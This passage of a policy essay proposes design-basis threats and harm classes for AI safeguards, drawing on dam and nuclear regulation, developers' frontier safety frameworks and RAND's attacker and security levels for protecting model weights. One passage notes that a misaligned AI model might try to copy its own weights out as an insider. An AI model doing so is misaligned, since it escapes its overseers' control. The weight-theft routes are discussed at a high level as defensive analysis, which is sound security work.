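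The public needs to know whether a plant meets its design-basis threat, and an exercise without a pass or fail can't show that, even if Groom is right about learning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) also objects to the loss of independent testing. The nuclear industry is moving toward roughly the arrangement AI developers already have, in which they run most of their own tests.

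The commission proposed wider changes in June 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that they would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, and says security would remain adequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) predicts that owners could "dramatically weaken" their protection. Whoever is right, nuclear security standards have risen after attacks and come under pressure to loosen between them. A standard for AI would likely face the same pressure, especially if it succeeded in preventing attacks.

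### Stolen weights stay stolen

A flood passes, and even when a dam fails, a good warning system can get people out of the way, as it did at Edenville. Nothing similar limits the harm from stolen weights, because the developer can't recall them and the thief can use them for as long as they remain useful.

A standard for weight security should therefore give credit only to measures that work before the thief has a complete copy. An alarm that goes off a week later may help the police but doesn't protect anyone from the model. For nuclear material of moderate strategic significance, the commission's June 2026 proposal would similarly require prompt detection and measures to delay bulk theft. For weights, the equivalents would be an alert within minutes and a limit on how fast data can leave the building.

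Protection also has to start before release, because a model can be stolen as soon as its weights exist, which may be months before any customer uses it. Backups and retired versions need protection for as long as they remain dangerous. Giving a developer extra time to meet the standard is riskier than giving a dam owner extra time to upgrade a spillway, because a single theft in the meantime would make the finished safeguards irrelevant to that model.

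### Attackers with AI

AI can also make attackers stronger, and evidence from 2026 suggests this can happen quickly. Anthropic's goal was to match its bounty participants' combined ability to find jailbreaks, and it took only from February to October to do so with an automated system. OpenAI's September finding about Astra's hacking ability is more relevant to theft than to jailbreaking.

Both companies were testing their own systems, with access that an outsider might not have. The results show what AI could add to an attack, but not how much it has added to real ones. Defenders can use the same tools, and Anthropic built its system to find weaknesses before attackers do. Still, a threat level based on what a small team could do in 2024 would be hard to justify now.

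The load on AI safeguards grows, partly because of the products they protect. The closest parallel in dam safety is hazard creep, but there the harm grows while the flood stays the same. The nuclear commission reviews its threat twice a year, which is a better model than rainfall estimates, some of which have stayed in use for decades. In 2023 Ee and colleagues suggested reassessing AI's effect on critical national functions at least every one to two years. Anthropic's system took eight months, so even a year now looks long.

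Frequent revision gives regulated companies little time to adjust. After the 2003 changes, the commission promised plant owners a period of "regulatory stability" for this reason. A drafter can avoid some revisions by specifying the attacker's resources and letting the testers use whatever tools they can buy with them on the day of the test. Two graduates with $20,000 and thirty days would then become more dangerous as AI improved, without anyone having to amend the rule. The developer would still have to keep up, but it would know the attacker's resources in advance. A fixed list of permitted tools would make the test easier to repeat, but the test would gradually stop reflecting what current attackers can do.

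### Borrowed engineering terms

Some critics think AI companies shouldn't use engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" at all. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers and safety organisations have redefined these terms so loosely that nobody can verify the resulting claims. A safety case is supposed to be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that society first has to decide what is acceptable, and it hasn't done so for AI.

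They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, comparable to the risks of everyday life. But he thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and others should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly worried about military uses of AI, but their criticism applies just as well to "design basis". A company that chose its own attacker, ran its own test and announced that it had met its design basis would have adopted little more than the term.

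The nuclear precedent is arguably less rigorous than this contrast implies, at least for security. In 2003 the commissioners decided by majority vote which attackers to defend against, without assigning probabilities or using written criteria. Their decision was still specific enough for owners to plan defences and for mock attack teams to test them. An AI standard could likewise be useful well before it was as rigorous as the best safety engineering.

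Methods borrowed from other fields can also expose gaps in what companies promise. Ee and colleagues applied cybersecurity frameworks to the voluntary commitments that leading developers made in July 2023 and found that the commitments omitted a good deal, including incident response and pre-release reviews tied to a risk assessment.

Neither reply excuses a company that uses the terms loosely. But a design-basis threat makes it easier to meet Khlaaf and Myers West's central demand, that the public and its representatives decide how much risk to accept. A legislator can do very little with a promise of "robust" safeguards, but could reasonably ask why the design-basis threat assumes an attacker with only $20,000.

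## Classing a model by the harm its safeguards must prevent

Whether it is enough to design safeguards against an attacker with $20,000 depends on what he could do with the model after defeating them. Dam regulators settle the equivalent question with hazard classes. A drafter could adopt the danger grades that AI developers already assign to their models, but these mostly measure what a model can do, and estimating from this how many people it could hurt takes considerable judgement.

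### Whom the model helps

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two. The lower threshold covers models that can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic technical background.

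In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its existing Preparedness Framework, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the EU. Tier 2 of the new framework covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "create known biological or chemical threats". Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what novices could have managed with the tools of 2021.

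Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) describes the person a model might help by their resources rather than their training. A model reaches the critical level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" an advantage "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* (April 2026) starts from a list of outcomes Meta wants to prevent. The mildest biological outcome on the list is the spread of "known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons for low and moderate skill actors". Meta issued version 2.1 under a new title in October.

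| Developer | Whom the model helps | Harm named | Help compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated for this threshold |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
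| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Known medium-impact weapons | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also describe models that help experts. A model meets Anthropic's higher threshold if it would enable a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs to design and deploy a new weapon that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

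The graver threshold involves helping experts make weapons, rather than helping less skilled people such as students. A student is mostly following known methods. Experts already know those methods, so a model has to be much more capable to help them, and what they make with it could be much worse.

### Ability and consequence

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which quantify the likelihood or severity of an outcome. A dam's hazard class is closer to a risk threshold, because it depends on who would be in the path of the flood if the dam failed.

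OpenAI's tiers measure ability almost exclusively. Tier 2 depends on how much a novice gains, and a "known" threat could be a toxin that kills one person or a virus that kills thousands. The Critical threshold that OpenAI says Astra has reached also measures what the model can do to well-protected systems, rather than how much harm an attack would do.

Google comes closest to measuring consequence. In April it added a lower level for the same actors, where the harm would be "significant but not severe", so the two levels differ mainly in the size of the harm. But the higher level refers to "expected" harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, and the probability depends on how many people will try. Suppose two assessors agree that a model would let a small group kill 10,000 people. If one puts the chance of this at 1% and the other at 0.01%, their estimates of expected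 harm are 100 deaths and 1 death. Dam regulators avoid this problem by leaving the probability of failure out of the hazard class.

Meta sorts its biological outcomes by impact but drops the distinction when it grades the model. A model that could "substantially contribute" to any outcome on the list is High risk, whether the weapon is known and of medium impact or new and far deadlier. One ground for rating a model Critical is that it would "uniquely enable" an attack and nothing can mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. The grade therefore depends partly on how good the safeguards are, as if a regulator put a dam in a lower class because it was in good repair.

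A good reason to grade models by ability is that developers can test it before release. An engineer can map the flood from a broken dam, but nobody can predict with similar confidence how many people would die if a model helped the wrong person. Singhal (2026) objects in *The Conscience Fallacy* that developers then judge the test results against their own standards, and Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar objection. Classes based on harm would meet only part of this objection, since someone would still have to set the thresholds, but a legislature could at least define them by number of deaths.

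Governments have also used the computing power spent on training as a cruder proxy for harm. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Like the height of a dam, computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. Singhal cites research in which relatively small models matched the results of larger ones after training on sufficiently specific data.

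### Whether two assessors would agree

Anthropic defines its terms most carefully, at least for novel weapons, where footnotes explain what counts as a well-resourced team and a small number of specialists. These definitions are recent. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) simply described a model that could significantly help threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". The new text is clearer, but it also covers less severe damage and requires the model to substitute for a scarce specialist rather than merely help. A model near the boundary could therefore have changed class in May even if nobody altered it.

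OpenAI's examples for each tier help, but some overlap. A model that "troubleshoots common failure modes without prompting" is an example of Tier 1, while Tier 2 includes information that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". An assessor who watched a model help a novice fix a failed experiment could justify either tier.

All four companies leave room for judgment in classing a model. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment", Google expects "some level of subjective analysis", Meta has no fixed set of evaluations, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide a model's class. In February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required more subjective assessments than it would like.

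A drafter can make agreement more likely before the science matures. Two teams could class the model separately, using the same written scenarios, and the higher class would apply if their answers differed. OpenAI already does something similar when it treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule this out. Some models will then have safeguards they don't need. A high class could also reflect either demonstrated danger or missing evidence, so the assessors should have to record which.

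### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 sets a threshold for harm. As OpenAI restates it, the law covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute to greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property damage or losses from a single incident. The statute also counts serious injuries towards the 50.

These numbers are an improvement on "catastrophic" or "severe". Two assessors who expect 200 deaths from the same scenario will put it on the same side of the threshold, even if they disagree about the model's scientific ability. But a single threshold creates only two classes, so a model that could help kill 60 people gets the same treatment as one that could help kill a million. FEMA's top hazard class has the same problem on a much smaller scale.

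The wording that accompanies the numerical thresholds leaves some room for dispute. If criminals used a model to take $20,000 each from 100,000 people, losses would total $2 billion, but it is unclear whether the whole fraud would count as a single incident. Meta lists large-scale fraud among its catastrophic outcomes whether or not it would. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with the statutory definition in separate documents, so a developer may be using two meanings of catastrophe at once.

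"Materially contribute" is harder to define. It leaves open how to class a model that offers dangerous help that is also available elsewhere.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Marginal risk is the counterpart of incremental consequence analysis. It depends heavily on which harm the developer assumes would happen anyway, the equivalent of the flood in dam safety. If that baseline is fixed, for example at the tools of 2021, the harm attributed to a model grows as AI improves. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis instead uses a moving baseline, in which the company argues that its own systems add relatively little, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

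The practical case for the moving baseline is that blocking an attacker who can get the same help from a rival's model achieves little and inconveniences legitimate users. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, its own release probably adds little risk, and it may accept weaker weight security on similar grounds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also covers the case where a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic also argues that if a cautious developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research.

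The objection to using marginal risk is that each developer can justify its weak safeguards by citing the others'. Suppose three companies have equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and a group using any one of them could kill 300 people. If one company improves its safeguards, the group will switch to another company's model, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero. All three could then leave their safeguards weak, although together they could prevent all 300 deaths.

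Dam owners don't have this excuse, because the engineer subtracts the damage done by a storm, which nobody can regulate. If they had it, the company that owned both Edenville and Sanford could have argued before the dams failed that improving Sanford was pointless while Edenville, upstream, could fail and overwhelm it. The company would have been using its neglect of one dam as a reason to neglect the other. FEMA's rule for dams in a row has the opposite effect, because it can only raise the upstream dam's class.

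The comparison is inexact because dams in a row can fail one after another, whereas an attacker needs only the most weakly safeguarded of several models. The excuse is arguably more tempting for AI developers, since no company is clearly upstream of the rest.

Regulators could still use marginal risk to set a model's safeguard requirement, but not its class. The baseline should include only help that no regulator can withdraw, such as published research and models whose weights anyone can already download. A rival's online service wouldn't qualify, because the rival could soon fix its safeguards. Even with this baseline, one company that released its weights would lower the requirement for all the others. A floor like the one FEMA sets for incremental studies would limit how far the requirement could fall.

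Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model accounts for only a small share of the total risk. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors'. Both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve that report. Anthropic has also committed to match or exceed its rivals' safety measures if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models have effective ones. These conditions are sensible, but they rely on Anthropic's own assessment of its rivals, which it admits will often be based on incomplete information.

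### A common scale

As long as each developer defines its own classes, a model's class depends partly on who made it. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate, and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence. Google thinks its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field applies them.

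OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but has not settled the exact threshold. The limits would form a common scale of ability rather than harm, and perplexity has the same weakness as computing power.

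Governments already grade other hazards in ways a drafter could copy. The US Department of Energy puts its more hazardous nuclear facilities into three categories, by whether an accident could do significant harm beyond the site, elsewhere on the site or only close by. Biosafety levels, from 1 to 4, grade the precautions a laboratory needs for the organisms it handles. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy similarly used AI Safety Levels to match capability levels to the protections they required. Anthropic has since decided that specific lists of controls for future models are "overly rigid". The nuclear categories are probably the better example, because they grade the harm and leave the protections to other rules, which can change more often.

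A first version for AI could use two lines that already exist:

| Class | Harm from the worst credible incident |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below SB 53's line of 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| 2 | Above that line but below the scale of COVID-19 |
| 3 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Class 2 is uncomfortably broad, since it runs from about 50 deaths to millions. A legislature might want to split it, perhaps at 10,000 deaths. Anyone classing a model needs to assume that its safeguards have failed. Otherwise, a well-protected model would be put in a lower class and qualify for weaker protection.

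### When to class a model again

A model's class can rise after release, as a dam's can through hazard creep. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and treats the boundary as moving with "tools, permissions and operating environments". For example, a model that can only answer questions may become much more dangerous once it can order materials and run laboratory software.

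Developers handle new tools better than any other trigger for reassessment. Meta requires a new assessment when a release adds tools, or software that lets a model carry out long tasks, if they materially increase dangerous capabilities. After smaller changes, a model keeps its existing grade, which is reasonable for each change but risky if many accumulate. Google addresses this risk by comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment, and drafters should copy that rule.

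Cheaper equipment is easier to miss than a change to the model itself. If the price of DNA synthesis or laboratory automation fell sharply, two graduates might be able to carry out a plan that once required a well-funded team. Meta promises to update its reports when circumstances materially alter a risk assessment. Such a price drop would presumably count, but Meta's examples are a major incident and a release that gives the model more scope to act. A drafter should also name some outside events, including a large fall in the cost of key equipment and the publication of an easier method. Outside events could also justify a lower class, as a new vaccine might.

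Wider access is a less obvious reason to reclass a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* points out that current thresholds determine what developers must do but little about who downstream may obtain a capability. Extra users make an attack more likely but not more deadly, so they shouldn't by themselves change a class based on consequence. But if the assessors assumed that only vetted researchers would use the model, their worst credible incident would be too mild for a public release.

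Triggers work only if someone monitors for them. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold, and a regulator could turn that list into binding triggers. Scheduled reviews would catch conditions the list missed. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, an interval that seems about right given how quickly its automated jailbreak system improved.

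### Classing an invented model

Suppose a developer plans to sell access to a model called Heron through ordinary paid accounts. The assessors switch off its safeguards and recruit 40 people with science degrees but no training in biology. Half use Heron, and the other half use only tools available in 2021. Experts judge that 8 of the 20 with Heron produce a workable plan for making a known pathogen, compared with 1 of the 20 without it. A team of recent PhDs tries to design a new pathogen with Heron's help and fails.

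The assessors then consider a written scenario in which two people release the known pathogen at a busy railway station. One team of analysts expects 200 deaths and the other 3,000. Both figures are above SB 53's threshold and far below the toll of COVID-19, so the assessors can put Heron in Class 2 without estimating how likely such an attack is.

The companies' own grades would vary more. Heron would probably cross Anthropic's lower threshold and reach OpenAI's Tier 2, and Meta would probably rate it High. Google's grade would depend on whether Google counted the deaths as severe or only significant harm.

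The developer objects that a rival's chatbot helped seven of twenty similar people. The assessors note this but don't change the class, because the rival could improve its safeguards. An older model whose weights anyone can download helped two of twenty. That might affect how strict the requirement should be, though Heron helped eight, which is still well above two.

Six months later, the developer connects Heron to an automated laboratory, which triggers a new assessment. The PhD team tries again, and this time specialists judge that the team's design could cause a pandemic as bad as COVID-19. Heron moves to Class 3, although its weights have not changed.

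## Choosing the attacker that weight security must withstand

Once a model has been assigned a class, someone must decide which attackers its safeguards have to keep from stealing the weights. RAND (2024) offers the closest equivalent to a design flood for theft. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts in security and AI, it describes five categories of attacker and matches each to a security level. RAND presents the levels as guidance and warns against treating them as a standard, but some developers' policies now refer to them.

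### Five attackers and 38 routes

The classes run from OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity. RAND defines each class by the attacker's resources, so the typical attackers in the table are only examples.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional hacker | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
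| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure (an insider has fewer resources but far more access) |
| OC4 | State-backed group on a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Leading state's top priority | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

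States are further ahead of other attackers than a comparison of budgets would suggest. An OC4 operation has $100,000 per person for a year's work, which would barely cover salaries. Its advantage is the tools and access that the state has already paid for and can reuse, so one more operation costs the state little. A criminal group with $10 million in cash wouldn't necessarily be an OC4 attacker, and a threat clause that specified only money wouldn't distinguish between the two.

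AI makes the classes ambiguous because RAND defines them by comparison. An OC3 operation, for example, is about as capable as ten experienced professionals. If a hobbyist with a good model can now do what took ten professionals in 2024, he arguably counts as OC3, even with only $1,000. This ambiguity is another reason to fix the attacker's resources in the rule and let testers use current tools.

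RAND also lists 38 routes to the weights, from unpatched software to armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organisations. Experts scored how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed by each route against an average technology company with basic defences. Here are five of RAND's scores, converted to the percentages they represent:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
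|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding an unknown software flaw | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing an employee | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reading signals that leak from hardware | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

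Success here means getting one step closer to the weights, and a thief usually has to combine several routes.

RAND used the scores to help decide which defences to require at each level. It generally introduced a defence against an attack route at the first level whose attacker had more than a 20% chance of succeeding by that route. A route with a 15% chance of success could therefore have no specific defence. That may be tolerable for one attempt, but five independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success.

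The evidence behind the scores is also incomplete. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Flood records are short, but dam engineers don't have to account for floods being concealed.

### What each security level adds

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five attackers. A system at SL3 can "likely thwart" an OC3 operation. The claims are weaker for higher levels. SL4 should probably stop most standard operations by leading states, while SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of their top-priority ones. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, RAND quantifies the attacker but not "likely". Two auditors could therefore agree on every fact about a company's security and still disagree about which level it meets.

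SL1 consists mostly of commercial security products and sensible settings. SL2 applies industry best practice across the whole company and keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. SL3 reduces the attack surface by letting fewer people reach the weights and requiring them to use software that makes copying difficult. The company also assumes that some attackers are employees or have unexpected abilities, so it needs two independent layers of security.

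At SL4, the company stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, and the number of independent layers of security rises to four. SL5 has eight. Except for copies in production use, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The loss of researcher productivity rises sharply at SL4.

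One SL4 measure uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, which works because weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes, or 2,000,000 megabytes, and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second in total. A complete copy would take

2,000,000 ÷ 1 = 2,000,000 seconds

or about 23 days. If the security team noticed within a day, the thief would have about 4% of the file. But if the limit applied separately to each of a thousand servers, the thief could finish in 33 minutes. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others expected them to fail and to severely disrupt legitimate use.

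The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A regulator who adopts SL4 or SL5 is therefore adopting a rough compromise between experts.

### Stolen ideas

An attacker who can't steal the weights may steal the methods used to make them instead. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. It keeps the five attackers and adds six attack routes, including surveillance and reading over someone's shoulder, which brings the number of routes to 44.

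People can pass on an insight in conversation, so limiting outgoing data does little to protect it. The main defence is to divide up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the highest security level, the proposed measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters for researchers. A company can aim for a different level for each asset, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

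A rule meant to prevent mass harm can reasonably address the theft of weights before the theft of research insights. A terrorist group with no data centre gains little from a better training method, though a rival state could gain years of progress. Insights are also poorly suited to a pass-or-fail test, because no tester can establish that a researcher has never disclosed them.

### The SL5 draft standard

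*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses RAND's strongest attacker as its reference, which is about 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion and several years. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers. It concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is meant to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

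The draft puts the weights in enclaves inside a network with no external connections. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and any transfer too large for the enclave's outgoing data limit must go on encrypted physical media. These rules might make training a model across several sites infeasible. Today's AI chips also don't meet the draft's requirements, partly because their makers' threat models exclude physical attacks.

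The main intended user is a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so companies could need the protection before it is available. According to MATS, a research training programme, the group is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

### The thieves that developers name

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) contains something close to a design-basis threat. The company's ASL-3 security standard, first applied to the model Claude Opus 4, is meant to protect against activist and criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and some employees. It covers state-sponsored groups only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and states that specifically target Anthropic.

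The list is more useful than a promise of "robust" security, but it names types of attacker without giving their resources. A corporate espionage team could have $50,000 or $50 million. Anthropic said it left out the strongest attackers because further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is reasonable for harm the thieves do themselves, but a state that steals a model may also sell it, share it with an ally or lose it to another thief.

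In April 2026, Anthropic recommended that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help threat actors make novel chemical or biological weapons and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic said it couldn't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

SL4 looks too low for the second kind of model. Anthropic's stated goal is that stealing such a model should not make anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. RAND designed SL4 to stop most of those states' standard operations, but stealing a model that could automate AI research would presumably be among their top priorities. Anthropic would also let developers stop treating members of a credible safety regime as threats to one another's weights. That seems optimistic, since governments that sign agreements still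 spy on each other.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, notes that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. Nevo also notes that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These were the companies' positions in 2025, and both have published new policies since.

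Companies that sign the safety and security part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to stating a "security goal", which specifies the threat actors their security is meant to withstand, including outside non-state attackers and insiders. But each company can decide how well funded to assume these attackers are.

### Whether to design for the strongest states

The best argument for designing against OC5 is that the strongest states have the most reason to steal the most capable models, and nobody can undo the theft. The defences also take years to build, so a company that waits until it has a model worth $1 billion to a foreign intelligence service will have nowhere secure to put it. Even if no state ever tries to steal a model, the same defences might stop weaker attackers whose abilities AI has improved.

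But RAND said in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and Nevo later wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and protect it from such an attack. A requirement that every developer is certain to fail won't help a regulator distinguish those who nearly meet it from those who neglect security. The PMF rule had the same weakness at Edenville.

It is also less clear what a top state would do with the model. A government with its own strong AI programme may gain little from the theft, and most governments have good reasons not to release a pathogen. This argument is fairly strong for models whose main danger is helping novices make weapons, but weak for a model that could automate AI research, which a state could use to catch up or pull ahead.

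A workable rule for the three harm classes proposed earlier might require protection against OC2 for Class 1, OC3 for Class 2 and OC4 for Class 3. OC3 suits Class 2 because it includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, which are among the thieves most likely to use a weapon. Developers of Class 3 models that could automate AI research would also need a plan with dates for protecting against OC5, starting with the buildings and hardware that take longest. Until they have that protection, the rule should state that a top-priority state operation exceeds the design basis.

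### The government's share

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only government has the authorities and capabilities that SL5 requires. It also argues that companies have too little incentive to pay for SL5, because each extra layer costs more while much of the benefit goes to society. Nevo makes the same point about incentives and adds that a company may fall behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't.

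Nevo proposes a national programme that would end in government-owned data centres, run in partnership with companies at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Thiergart and colleagues are less certain how much government involvement is necessary. They describe their staff vetting as the closest that private companies can feasibly come to security clearances, and leave open whether it would be enough.

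American nuclear regulators exempt plant owners from defending against enemy states, but the same exemption would work badly for AI. A state that attacked a nuclear plant would risk war, whereas states routinely steal secrets. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

It makes more sense to assign each security task to whoever can do it. The developer controls how many copies of the weights exist, who can reach them and how fast data can leave. A government can check job candidates against intelligence records, warn companies about planned attacks and test their defences with techniques that private firms don't have. A rule that covers only the developer's tasks leaves it unclear who is responsible when a foreign agent passes a company's background check.

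### Insiders

RAND includes insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate. But the defenses only partly overlap, so a company could be well protected against one threat and exposed to the other. SL2 leaves insiders out, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A threat clause should therefore describe the insider separately.

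An insider's access matters more than their job title. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders, who neither have nor can request access to systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have or can request that access, as well as employees compromised by a state. RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the research team, whom Anthropic's standard would probably exclude. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's 2026 recommendations go much further and cover employees up to and including the chief executive.

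The number of insiders the rule specifies also matters. Anthropic requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights, and the SL5 draft requires two people for critical operations. These controls are a strong defence against one dishonest employee, but two who work together may be able to approve each other's requests. A rule that specifies two insiders therefore requires another defence, such as hardware that nobody on the staff can override.

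Companies can also limit how many employees have access to the weights, which leaves attackers fewer people to bribe. If each employee with access independently has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or helping someone else to, the annual chance that at least one does so is about 2% with 20 employees and 39% with 500. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the low tens of people, but others thought this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

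Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned AI models as a kind of insider, since a model might try to copy its own weights out. Their first draft has no measures specific to this threat, although many of the defences against state attackers would help.

### Audits and attack tests

An auditor can check whether a company has the controls it claims to have and whether staff follow them. These checks are necessary, but a high score can be misleading because security against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. A company could pass 95% of the checks and still have its weights stolen from a poorly protected server that holds a forgotten copy.

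Attack tests are meant to find such gaps. RAND introduces basic tests at SL2. At SL3, it requires an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code, so the tests also cover what an insider could do. At SL4, the testers need experience with intelligence agencies and must try to extract the weights.

Hired testers can't do everything a state can. For example, they can't blackmail a real employee, and they are unlikely to use up a valuable unknown software flaw on a test. Nevo therefore proposes quarterly exercises led by American military and intelligence agencies, using unknown flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' login details. These exercises would be more realistic, but the results would probably be secret, so the public would have to trust the agencies' account of them.

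Testing can't directly establish a low chance of theft either. To show with 95% confidence that a given operation would succeed less than 5% of the time, testers would have to fail 59 times in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. At the OC4 level, those 59 attempts would cost $590 million and take 5,900 person-years.

A cheaper method is to test the stages separately. One team starts outside, another starts with a researcher's laptop, and a third starts on the servers that hold the weights and tries to remove a dummy file of the same size. Suppose the results suggest that an attacker has a 50% chance of entering the network, a 30% chance of getting from there to the servers, and a 20% chance of getting a full copy out in time. The chance of a complete theft is then

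0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03

or 3%. The multiplication is valid only if each figure assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier stages, and if no single weakness lets him skip several at once. If he had a 5% chance of recruiting an administrator who controls both the servers and the alarms, that route alone would be likelier than the 3% for all the stages combined. The developer's safety case should therefore explain why no such person exists, and the auditors should try to find one.

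Little public evidence shows which level any developer has reached. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said that it had added more than 100 security controls, that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related roles, and that outsiders had audited the design of its controls. It holds several standard certifications, which show that it manages security systematically but not which attackers it could stop. Its limits on outgoing data were preliminary, and it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls. The report mentions penetration tests but not how far the testers got.

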